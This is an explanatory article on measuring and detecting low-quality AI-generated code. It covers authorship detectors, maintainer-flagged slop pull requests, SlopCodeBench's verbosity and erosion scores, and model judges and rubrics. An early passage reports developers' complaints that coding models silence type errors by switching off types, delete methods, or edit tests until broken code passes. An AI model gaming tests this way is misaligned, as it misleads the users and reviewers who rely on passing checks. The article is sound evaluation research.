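# Using AI to detect and reduce low-quality AI-generated code, and how far such measurements can be trusted

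## What is slop in code, and what would it mean to detect it?

In software, slop is AI-generated code that may well work but is needlessly long, duplicated, badly structured or unsuited to its project. According to Fortune (2025), the word meant soft mud in the 1700s and later anything of little value, before Merriam-Webster made it the 2025 word of the year in its newest sense, poor digital content that people make with AI, usually in bulk. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read a codebase, edit files and run tests. Programmers use the word "slop" to complain that these agents can produce a thousand-line change in minutes, which somebody then has to read.

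*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the forum Hacker News in which developers discussed AI slop. It adopts an earlier description of slop as work that looks competent on the surface, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced by anyone. Slop can waste a reader's time even when it contains no hallucinations, which are false statements by a model. Unlike spam, it doesn't need a commercial motive, and a well-meaning volunteer can submit it. In code, developers complain of models that silence a type error by switching off the type, delete a method instead of fixing it, or edit a test until broken code passes.

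People disagree about where slop begins. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, said in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones kept arriving, often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Stenberg does not call these slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes et al. (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, call them slop because the extra length makes more work for reviewers and gives them nothing. Whether a program should flag verbose but correct work therefore depends on which definition it uses.

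### One function, written twice

Suppose a project already has a helper that tidies email addresses, and a developer asks for a function that returns the addresses of all active users. Here are two answers.

```python
# Already in the project
def normalize_email(text):
    return text.strip().lower()

# Version 1
def active_emails(users):
    # Initialize an empty list to store the results
    result_list = []
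    # Check whether there are any users to process
    if len(users) == 0:
        return result_list
    # Loop over every user
    for user in users:
        is_active = user["active"]
        if is_active:
            email = user["email"]
            stripped_email = email.strip()
            lowercase_email = stripped_email.lower()
            result_list.append(lowercase_email)
    return result_list

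# Version 2
def active_emails(users):
    return [normalize_email(u["email"]) for u in users if u["active"]]

# Tests: both versions pass
users = [{"email": " Ana@Site.org ", "active": True},
         {"email": "bo@site.org", "active": False}]
assert active_emails(users) == ["ana@site.org"]
assert active_emails([]) == []
```

Version 1 takes fifteen lines to do what version 2 does in two. Its check for an empty list is unnecessary, because the loop would return an empty list anyway, and its comments repeat the code beneath them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar patterns in code written by agents, including pointless emptiness checks and names that occur only once.

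The more serious flaw, which is harder to see, is that version 1 contains its own copy of the rule for tidying addresses. If the developers later decide that the rule should also remove a trailing full stop, they will edit the helper and the tests above will still pass, but version 1 will keep returning addresses in the old form.

Version 1 lacks maintainability, which is how easily people or agents can understand, change and extend code later. Under ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, as quoted by the software-architecture site arc42, maintainability depends on how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. It is therefore partly relative to who maintains the code. A file can be easy for its author to maintain but hard for a newcomer, or for an agent that sees the codebase for the first time.

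### Three questions that people confuse

The two versions differ in how easy they are to maintain, not in whether they work, at least as far as the tests can check. We also can't tell from the code whether an AI wrote it, since a hurried student could have written version 1 and a good model could have written version 2.

The ISO (2023) standard also keeps these matters separate. It defines functional correctness as the capability to give accurate results to the intended users, lists maintainability separately in its quality model, and has no characteristic for who or what wrote the code. In practice, people conflate these matters because the volume of AI-written code is what made them worry about slop. A team worried about slop may well use a tool that detects AI authorship, and researchers have tested such tools on a large scale.

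### Why detecting AI authorship is not detecting slop

Precision and recall describe a detector's performance. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags. For an authorship detector, "bad" means AI-written. Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but very poor precision.

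In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection in a realistic setting. They collected 7.8 million commits (recorded changes to a codebase) from 1,226 open-source repositories, removed the signatures that agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot leave, and trained detectors to identify the agents' commits. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The most precise detector had a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497. In a batch of 10,000 commits with the same share of agent commits, it would find about 293 of the 590 made by agents and wrongly flag about 590 made by humans. Some of those "human" commits may be unsigned agent work, so the true precision could be higher.

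The same detector looks much better when measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random agent commit above a random human one. Its AUC was 0.859, where 0.5 is chance. Its precision is still low because agent commits are rare, so even a small error rate on the far more numerous human commits produces many false alarms.

A detector that read only the commit message, the author's note about the change, also reached 0.859, while one that read only the code change reached 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, their main detector fell to 0.543 on Claude Code. The recent model gpt-6-sol, with sixteen labelled examples in its prompt, did about as well as the simpler detectors on a smaller sample. The detectors therefore recognise agents mostly by their long messages and large changes, and the length of a message reveals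 very little about whether the code is easy to change.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of detectors on code itself, with two million samples in nine programming languages from humans and 77 models. It has three tasks: tell human code from machine code, identify the model family, and sort code into human, machine, hybrid and adversarial (machine code made to look human). Scores are given as macro-F1, which calculates the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class and then averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

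On the first task, the detectors were trained on solutions to algorithmic problems in three languages, then tested on other languages and other kinds of software. The best trained detector scored 43.05 out of 100, below the 45.73 for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without training on the task, scored 62.31 on a subsample. Averaged over detectors, macro-F1 was 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of code, and 0.20 when only the kind of code was new. All the detectors mistook some of the same human-written files for AI work, but no AI-written file was misclassified by all of them. On the third task, the best model scored 61.65 and labelled 58.1% of the hybrid code as wholly machine-written.

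Detectors have since improved. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small code model on human files and another on files by newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, then compared the probabilities that the two copies assign to each token. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories that predate 2022. Without training on AICD Bench's own data, however, their best variant caught only 15.9% of the AI files in the benchmark's first task, at a threshold that allows one false alarm per hundred human files. It also struggled when a model had filled gaps in human code, which is how many developers use AI coding tools.

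Even a perfect authorship detector would not measure code quality. The labels in AICD Bench record only the code's origin, and Orel and colleagues filtered out highly verbose and badly structured code, which is where one would look for slop.

Whether a human or an AI wrote the code also predicts its quality only loosely. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before merging) from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin. The agents did not get the same tasks, so these rates don't cleanly rank code quality, but a detector that only labels code as AI-written would put the agents with the lowest and highest revert rates in the same category.

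A controlled experiment by Patel, Hou and colleagues, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), supports this. They took human and agent implementations of the same functions, checked that both passed the same tests, and had an agent make the same later change to each. They used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all now well behind the strongest models. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the later change succeeded less often on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Agent code was therefore harder to change on average, but in 35.7% of the 454 cases where the two outcomes differed, the change succeeded only on the agent's code. Each condition ran only once, so luck accounts for some of these cases. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial in which human developers made the later changes, found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was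 any slower or faster to build on, though it tested early assistants.

### What maintainers label as slop

If authorship is the wrong target, one might instead ask the people who have to work with the code. In open-source projects, these are the maintainers, who are responsible for a codebase and decide which changes to merge. They are under pressure. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that across 294 widely used projects, the volume of pull requests rose after 2025 while the share merged fell.

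In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had called slop. They looked for "slop" or a similar term in the title or label, up to the end of July 2026, and found 1,959 pull requests. A manual check removed 173 false positives, such as those where "slop" meant something else, so the search had a precision of 91.17%. Its recall is unknown because it misses slop that maintainers closed without naming it.

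The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from 76 repositories, and two, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, supplied about 42%. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off, although part of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop". Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786. Half of those they rejected were closed within about six hours. Only 13.9% of the authors had disclosed AI use at the outset. The pull requests were typically small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so size alone would not have singled them out.

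Raskin and colleagues then sorted the reasons that maintainers gave. A pull request can have more than one.

| Category | Reasons from maintainers, with number of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Desk rejection | too little evidence of testing (67), build failure (42), explicit trace of an AI (7) |
| Bad code | fix does not solve the problem (64), possibly malicious (3) |
| Already done | duplicate (76), issue already fixed (18), superseded (12) |
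| Unaware changes | pointless (92), speculative (46), issue assigned to someone else (15), trivial (5) |
| Unreasonable diff | makes no sense (122), inconsistent (49), wrong size (37), low quality (36) |
| Policy violation | AI policy (141), contribution guidelines (88), misuse of the repository (13) |
| Contributor's profile | suspicious profile (82), unresponsive author (20) |
| Arbitrary judgment | "looks AI to me" (117), opposition to AI (9) |
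| Undisclosed | no reason (439) |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests have no stated reason, but they counted 439 without one, about a quarter of the 1,779 they could still annotate. Of those 439, 339 come from the two dominant repositories.

Maintainers use the label for all three of the questions above. Build failures and incorrect fixes concern whether the code works. The AI policies and the "looks AI to me" closures concern who wrote it, or whether the author admitted using AI. Comparatively few reasons concern the quality of the code itself. Many of the rest concern fit with the project, such as when someone had already fixed the bug or nobody wanted the feature. Version 1 of the e-mail function has a mild form of this problem because it ignores an existing helper. A program that reads only the changed lines cannot find such problems, however well it judges style.

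### Graders, and how to measure agreement

A grader is any automatic procedure that scores code or passes or fails it. Tests, the oldest kind, run the code and compare the results with expected ones. Maintainers still reject many changes that pass them. A static measure is a number computed by fixed rules from the text or structure of code, without running it or consulting a model. SlopCodeBench, for example, has static measures of redundant lines ("verbosity") and concentrated complexity ("erosion"). A model judge is a language model asked to score a piece of code or to choose between two. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and writes comments on specific problems, as a human colleague would.

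To find out whether a grader is any good, researchers compare it with human ratings, merge decisions or later outcomes. The obvious statistic is the share of items on which two raters agree, and it is misleading when one answer is much commoner than the other. Take two raters who each read 100 files and each mark 20 as slop. They agree on 84 files:

| | Rater B: slop | Rater B: not slop |
|---|---|---|
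| Rater A: slop | 12 | 8 |
| Rater A: not slop | 8 | 72 |

Agreement of 84% sounds strong. But if both had handed out their 20 marks at random, they would have agreed on "slop" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and on "not slop" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 0.68 of the agreement comes free. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.50

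A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If rater B had marked nothing as slop, the two raters would still have agreed on 80 files, but kappa would have been 0. Precision and recall are also lower than the 84% agreement rate. With rater A as the standard, 12 of rater B's 20 flags are correct and B finds 12 of the 20 bad files, so both are 60%.

Krippendorff's alpha similarly corrects for chance, but is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here the raters disagree on 0.16 of the files. Two marks drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 0.32 of the time, so alpha is also about 0.50. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can count a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

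Neither statistic means much unless we know what question the raters had to answer. Raskin and colleagues report kappas between 0.90 and 1.00 for matters of record, such as who closed a pull request or whether its author disclosed AI use. They chose not to compute agreement on the reasons for the closures, which take judgment to identify.

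## How much slop can be measured without a language model?

Static measures avoid disagreement between raters, because anyone who runs the same tool on the same file gets the same number. The tools take seconds to run and cost almost nothing. People still have to use judgment when they decide what the tool should count. Research on slop relies mostly on counts of branches, repeated code and known wasteful patterns.

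### Branches, copies and patterns

Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of decision points in a function plus one. A decision point is a place where the program can go more than one way, such as an `if`, a loop or an exception handler. Version 1 of the e-mail function has two `if`s and a loop, so its complexity is 4. Version 2 has a loop and a condition in its single line, so its complexity is 3. The scores barely differ, and both are far below 10. Orlanski and colleagues, following the Python analysis tool Radon, treat a function as highly complex when it scores above 10.

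Cyclomatic complexity doesn't account for how branches are arranged. A function that compares a command name with twelve options, one after another, scores 13, even though it is easy to read. A function with twelve nested conditions also scores 13. Cognitive complexity, a newer measure, adds a penalty for nesting. *scb-check*, the command-line tool that computes SlopCodeBench's scores, now reports both measures.

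Clone detection looks for repeated code. Comparing raw text would miss copies that differ only in layout, so scb-check first parses each file into a syntax tree, a nested outline of its statements and expressions. It then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each block in the tree and reports the blocks whose hash occurs at least twice. This finds code that an agent has pasted and left unchanged. It would miss the duplicated rule in version 1, which behaves the same as the existing helper but has a different tree because it strips and lowercases an address in separate statements, while the helper does both at once.

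Pattern rules search the same kind of tree for constructions listed in advance. SlopCodeBench writes its rules for the search tool AST-Grep, and its public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, displays them. One rule has the pattern `$A < $B and $B < $C`, where each name with a dollar sign stands for any expression. It matches `0 < age and age < 18` and recommends Python's shorter form, `0 < age < 18`. Others match loops over `range(len(seq))`, hand-written code for finding a minimum, and long chains of type checks.

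Such a rule finds its pattern reliably, but whether the pattern makes code worse is a matter of opinion. Few developers would struggle to maintain `0 < age and age < 18`. Another rule flags code that copies data by converting it to JSON text and back. Replacing that with an ordinary copy may change what the program does, because the round trip also turns tuples into lists. A check for missing values is clutter deep inside a program but good practice where outside data comes in, so scb-check lets developers mark a function as a "boundary" and then hides any matches inside it.

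### Agents that have to extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent only one task. Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to find out what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. The full release has 36 problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a description of what it should do. At each later checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and extends its existing code.

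In one problem, for example, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version can pass every test at that checkpoint but will have to undo the work twice later.

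The agent chooses its own functions and files, and never sees the tests. Between checkpoints it keeps its working directory but loses the conversation, so it can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading the code. The tests run the program through the command line or a web interface, and each checkpoint includes all the tests from earlier ones.

The problems are hard. GPT 5.5, the best performer on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, passed every test at 14.3% of checkpoints and passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the description spells out, at 65.3%. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the newest models on this leaderboard, but the company's leaderboards for other benchmarks include GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The results below therefore concern models at least a generation old.

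### Verbosity and erosion

At every checkpoint, Orlanski and colleagues compute two scores between 0 and 1. The first is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that belong to a clone) / (all lines of code)

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines flagged by the paper's 137 rules or by the clone detector. A line counts once however many times it is flagged. If a program has 200 lines, the rules flag 50, the clone detector flags 30, and 10 lines are flagged by both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200 = 0.35.

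The second score, erosion, concerns where the complexity of a program sits. Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to patch new logic into an existing function instead of writing a new one, until a few functions do nearly everything. They first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps length from swamping complexity. Erosion is then the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Take a program with three functions:

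| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 14 | 100 | 14 × 10 = 140 |

Only C exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 140/186, or 0.75. Suppose a developer splits C into two functions, each with a complexity of 8, 49 lines and therefore a mass of 56. Total mass falls only from 186 to 158, but erosion drops to zero. The split is an improvement if the two functions do separate jobs. But erosion would also be zero if the developer had simply cut C in the middle and passed a dozen variables from one half to the other, which may make the code harder to follow than before.

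Erosion can also fall while a program gets longer. If C stays the same and someone adds ten functions, each with a complexity of 2 and 49 lines, each new function has a mass of 14. The total mass rises to 326 and erosion falls from 0.75 to 0.43, although the program is 490 lines longer and nothing in it has improved. Verbosity has the same weakness because it is also a share, so padding that matches no rule improves the score.

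Both versions of the e-mail function have an erosion of zero. Version 1 can have higher verbosity if a rule matches its needless emptiness check, but the scores do not reflect its worst flaw, the second copy of the tidying rule.

### What happened to the agents' code

A trajectory is one agent's path through all the checkpoints of a problem. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, had 20 problems and 11 models and reported 80% for erosion and 89.8% for verbosity.

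A problem called forge, which asks for a command-line program that manages resources, shows how this happens. Opus 4.7 began with a `main()` function of 38 lines and complexity 13, and used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, `main()` had 240 lines and complexity 92, and its mass had grown about eighteenfold. The agent had stopped using the library and was reading the options by hand. It handled each of seven options twice, once for the form `--X val` and once for `--X=val`, repeating the same few lines each time instead of using a shared helper.

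In a January 2026 interview, Orlanski said that agents avoided well-tested libraries, rarely deleted anything, and ignored functions they had written at earlier checkpoints, writing the logic again and sometimes getting it wrong. Clone detection finds some of this repetition. But code that an agent should have deleted or taken from a library raises neither score if its structure is ordinary.

The leaderboard shows how much the scores depend on things other than the model. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent.

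| Model and harness | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Lines that rules flag | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, Codex | 14.3% | 0.494 | 0.269 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi CLI | 10.7% | 0.764 | 0.399 | 35.9% | 12.9% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 8.2% | 0.759 | 0.357 | 32.7% | 8.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7, Claude Code | 2.6% | 0.500 | 0.265 | 22.7% | 10.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenCode | 1.5% | 0.746 | 0.418 | 37.9% | 14.6% |

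MiniMax M2.7 has the lowest verbosity on the leaderboard in one harness and the highest in another. The reasoning setting also differed between those two runs, so the harness may not explain the whole gap, but such a large gap within one model is a reason to be cautious about ranking models by these scores. A system that solved 2.6% of checkpoints also looks as clean as the one that solved the most, perhaps because a program that leaves out much of what the user asked for has fewer chances to become convoluted.

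The same model can also, by chance, produce quite different programs from one attempt to the next. In the first release of the benchmark, in December 2025, Orlanski and colleagues repeated some runs on three problems with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and GPT-5.2. The standard deviation of a model's test pass rate across its own repeated runs averaged 31% of the mean at the last checkpoint, up from 12% at the first. For the relative growth in lines of code, it was 43%.

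### Is human code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues ran their measures on 473 maintained Python repositories, because rising scores would mean little if all software showed the same trend. Average verbosity was 0.44 for agent code and 0.19 for human code, and average erosion was 0.68 and 0.34 respectively. Agent code therefore appears to be about twice as bad on both measures.

The verbosity gap may exaggerate the difference between agent and human code, because Orlanski and colleagues built their rules to capture wasteful patterns that agents produce. Counting one group's bad habits in two groups will probably find more in the first, even if the second has just as many bad habits of its own. The March 2026 version of the paper, which used 48 human repositories, reports the two components of verbosity separately. The rules flagged 32% of agent lines and 11% of human lines. Clone detection,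 which doesn't use a list of agent habits, found 8% and 6%, so nearly the whole gap comes from the rules.

This objection applies less to the growth of verbosity. In the same version, Orlanski and colleagues attribute most of the increase to duplication, while the density of rule matches grew by only 15.6%. The erosion measure does not use the rules, and its gap is just as wide.

The agents wrote small new programs, while many of the human repositories are large and mature. Orlanski and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ in task, age and development process. Data from the smaller human projects suggests that size alone doesn't explain the gap in scores. Eight of the 48 repositories in the March version have 2,600 lines or fewer, and their published scores average 0.17 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, compared with 0.15 and 0.31 for all 48. However, eight projects are few,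 and their erosion ranges from 0 to 0.93, since one large function can determine a small program's whole score.

The larger panel partly addresses the point about maturity, since 114 of its 473 repositories have fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. But it does not address differences in the kind of program. Every SlopCodeBench problem requires a command-line tool or a web service, and such programs need code that picks an action from a list of commands. A plain list of choices has high cyclomatic complexity even when it is easy to read. Opus 4.7's first `main()` for forge scored 13, before later requirements could have degraded it. Many of the human repositories are libraries, which need such functions less. Settling the matter would require human developers to build the same programs from the same sequence of requirements.

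Human code also gets worse with age, and more often than the headline suggests. Of 378 repositories with enough history, 68% ended up more verbose than they began, compared with 75.5% of agent trajectories. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories for which Orlanski and colleagues could compare it, and in 77% of agent trajectories. The difference in speed is larger. Per checkpoint, verbosity rose by 0.0144 in agent code and 0.0022 in human code, and erosion by 0.0264 and 0.0053. But these rates don't have a common unit, because a checkpoint for an agent is a new set of features in a young program, while for a repository it is one of up to 30 commits that the researchers sampled from its history. A feature that doubles the size of a new program would hardly affect the measurements of a mature one.

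AI has surely helped write some of the supposedly human code by now, but this seems to have had little effect on the comparison. In 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median change was +0.002 in verbosity and +0.014 in erosion.

One exception in the panel is instructive. The repository huggingface/transformers, a popular library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the average for agents. The reason is that it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, so similar code appears in many files. This makes each model readable on its own, at the price of repeating a fix in many places. Maintainers can reasonably prefer either arrangement, but clone detection penalises only one of them. (The same project was among the two that supplied the most slop pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study, so its maintainers are hardly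 indifferent to quality.)

Other comparisons of AI and human code with static measures disagree with one another. Orlanski and colleagues cite two of them. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou and colleagues, July 2024) found that AI code had fewer lines but higher cyclomatic complexity. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, August 2025) found that AI code had lower total complexity but more security vulnerabilities. Both tested models that are now well out of date. Their findings may also be compatible with SlopCodeBench's, because total complexity can fall while the remaining complexity becomes concentrated in fewer functions, and erosion measures only that concentration. Still, a claim that AI code is "more complex" or "more bloated" than human code is incomplete without the measure, the task and the model.

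### Counting lines

The simplest static measure is the number of lines. Sebastian, who works on measuring sloppy code at the software company Earendil, tried several approaches and reports in the post *If coding is solved, what now?* (September 2026) that the change in lines of code was a "surprisingly effective" signal of sloppiness, though it would stop being one if people began to optimise for it. The post also gives SlopCodeBench scores for some of Sebastian's own projects, which agents had largely written. Many had a verbosity of up to 0.4 and an erosion of up to 0.75. This suggests that agents write verbose, eroded code outside the benchmark too, but the scores can't show whether the rules are fair to agents, since these projects were also largely agent-written.

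An appendix to SlopCodeBench gives better evidence for counting lines, and casts some doubt on the paper's own measures. If erosion makes code hard to extend, a program with high erosion at one checkpoint should give the agent trouble at the next. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures with the share of tests the agent passes at the next checkpoint, and with the cost of running that checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

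| Measure at one checkpoint | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Mean complexity | −0.046 | 0.218 |
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Rule matches per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Share of cloned lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |

Erosion is practically unrelated to whether the next extension works, and only weakly related to its cost. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine variants of the formula, with thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 and different weights for length, and got much the same results. The findings are also consistent with their prompt experiment, in which instructions against slop made code cleaner but did not detectably improve correctness. A plain line count is more strongly related to both the success and the cost of the next extension than any more refined measure.

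Part of the correlation arises because programs grow with every checkpoint and later checkpoints are often harder, so length partly reflects how far the agent has got. Reading code also costs money, so a longer program is more expensive to extend even if every line is necessary. No human readers took part in these tests, and a function with a complexity of 92 may give an agent little trouble but still be too hard for a person to debug.

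Line counts are most useful for comparing two answers to the same request, such as the two versions of the e-mail function. Across different requests, the count mostly reflects how much the user asked for. Adding tests or handling errors properly also makes the count worse, while squeezing five operations into an unreadable line improves it. Line counts would also miss most of what maintainers complain about, since the pull requests they called slop were typically small.

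### How the measure changed

SlopCodeBench did not always do without a language model. In the December 2025 release, Orlanski and colleagues used a model judge with 45 criteria alongside the AST-Grep rules, and calculated verbosity differently:

verbosity = (rule violations + judge violations) / (lines of code) + (trivial wrappers + single-use functions) / (all functions)

A trivial wrapper is a function that only returns another function's result. Erosion was the percentage of functions with complexity above 10, counting those above 30 twice, plus the number of warnings per line from Ruff, which checks Python code for common faults.

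The old formulas had clear defects. A line that broke three rules counted three times, so verbosity had no fixed maximum. Reducing erosion could also increase verbosity, because splitting an overgrown function into helpers lowered erosion, but each helper that the program called only once raised verbosity.

The March 2026 paper dropped the judge and adopted the formulas given above. Orlanski and colleagues wanted measures they could compute at every checkpoint and compare across agents and problems, but they do not say this is why they removed the judge. The project's code repository, SprocketLab's *SlopCodeBench (SCBench)*, still included the judge as an optional command in April 2026.

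The new definitions changed a finding as well as the numbers. In December, Orlanski and colleagues reported that agents made less progress where erosion built up. With the later definition of erosion, and many more problems and models, the correlation between erosion and the next pass rate was only −0.018, as shown in the table above.

The verbosity measure is still changing. The paper has 137 rules, while the leaderboard lists 341 patterns, 205 of them unique. Kimi K2.6 has a verbosity of 0.51 in the paper and 0.399 on the leaderboard, evidently for the same run, since the solve rates, cost and erosion match. *scb-check* has since added separate rules for structure, which count trivial wrappers toward verbosity again. It also accepts languages other than Python, but counts only cloned lines in them, so a TypeScript project will tend to look less verbose than a Python project of the same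 quality. A verbosity of 0.3 therefore means little without knowing the tool version and the language.

Static rules only partly replaced the judge. The judge's criteria included comments that narrate the code, like those in version 1, unrequested features, and hand-written versions of standard operations. A rule can match some hand-written operations, such as a search for a minimum, if someone has listed them. It cannot identify an unrequested feature, because the code contains no record of what the user asked for.

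## How does a language model grade code, and what sways its verdict?

A model judge receives the request along with the code, so it can flag a feature that nobody asked for, which a static rule cannot. The comments, the variable names and anything else in the prompt can also influence its verdict. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering. It describes a judge by its inputs (the criteria, the code and sometimes a reference solution) and its output (a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation).

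### Scores and choices

The simplest judge reads one piece of code and returns one score. To grade version 1 of the e-mail function, a team might write this prompt:

```
A developer asked for a function that returns the
addresses of all active users.

Rate the maintainability of the function below from
1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Reply in JSON with a
one-sentence reason, followed by the score.

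[code of version 1]
```

An invented but plausible output would be:

```
{"reason": "Clear names and helpful comments, though
            the emptiness check is unnecessary.",
 "score": 4}
```

The prompt has the model give its reason first so that it examines the code before choosing a number. The output still misses the worst flaw, the second copy of the tidying rule, because the prompt did not include the existing helper. The score of 4 also has no fixed meaning, because the model has to decide how many points to deduct for an unnecessary check.

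A pairwise judge is given the request and two versions of the code, and picks the better version. If it is given both versions of the e-mail function, it can at least detect that one calls `normalize_email` and the other does not. But it only ranks the versions, so it picks one even when both are bad.

Most benchmarks of judge accuracy use pairs, because a pair can have a known right answer. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro write several solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems. They then paired a solution that passed all of the contest's tests with one that failed at least one. They did the same for repairs of faulty code, and for test cases, where the judge has to pick which of two expected outputs is correct. They showed the resulting 5,352 pairs to 26 judges in both orders. Random guessing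 would score 50%.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1% accuracy over the three tasks. Most judges without built-in reasoning (a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer) scored below 60%. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code, even though the tests had determined which answer was correct.

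Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each solution in a pair separately, on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared the two scores. About half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B, for instance, gave the better score to the correct solution in 39.5% of pairs and to the wrong one in 11.4%, and tied the rest. When its scores differed, they favored the correct solution about 78% of the time, so a tie is best read as no verdict. Jiang and colleagues conclude that single scores suit code poorly because a solution is either correct or not. That argument does not apply to maintainability, which comes in degrees.

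### A rubric, item by item

A rubric splits the verdict into smaller questions. Here is one for the e-mail function, with a weight for each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the addresses of active users only | 3 | yes | yes |
| Tidies addresses with the project's existing helper | 2 | no | yes |
| Adds no unnecessary checks | 1 | no | yes |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, so version 1 gets 3/6 = 0.5 and version 2 gets 1. A developer who disagrees with the 0.5 can see which answer or weight to dispute.

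Writing good criteria often requires knowledge of the project. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent that explores the repository first. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a general measure of patches, which are sets of proposed changes to a codebase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code as it stood before the change and writes a rubric of about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4, which has no tools and cannot see the repository, then reads the request, the patch and the criteria, and answers yes or no for each criterion. It doesn't see the weights, in case they influence its answers. The median cost was $0.25 to write a rubric and half a cent to judge a patch with it.

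Gerek and colleagues had a language model score 7,291 patches against rubrics. Fifteen AI systems wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from twelve Python repositories. Patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average, and those that failed scored 0.513. A passing patch outscored a failing patch for the same task with a probability of 0.826. But 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one, and 9.4% of the developers' own merged solutions scored below 0.5. A low score for a merged solution may mean that the rubric included an unnecessary requirement, that the model misread the patch, or that the solution really was incomplete.

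Scores vary more with the choice of criteria than with the judge's yes-or-no answers. When Gerek and colleagues judged the same patch five times with the same rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the agent wrote a new rubric each time, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. Scores from different rubrics are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same task.

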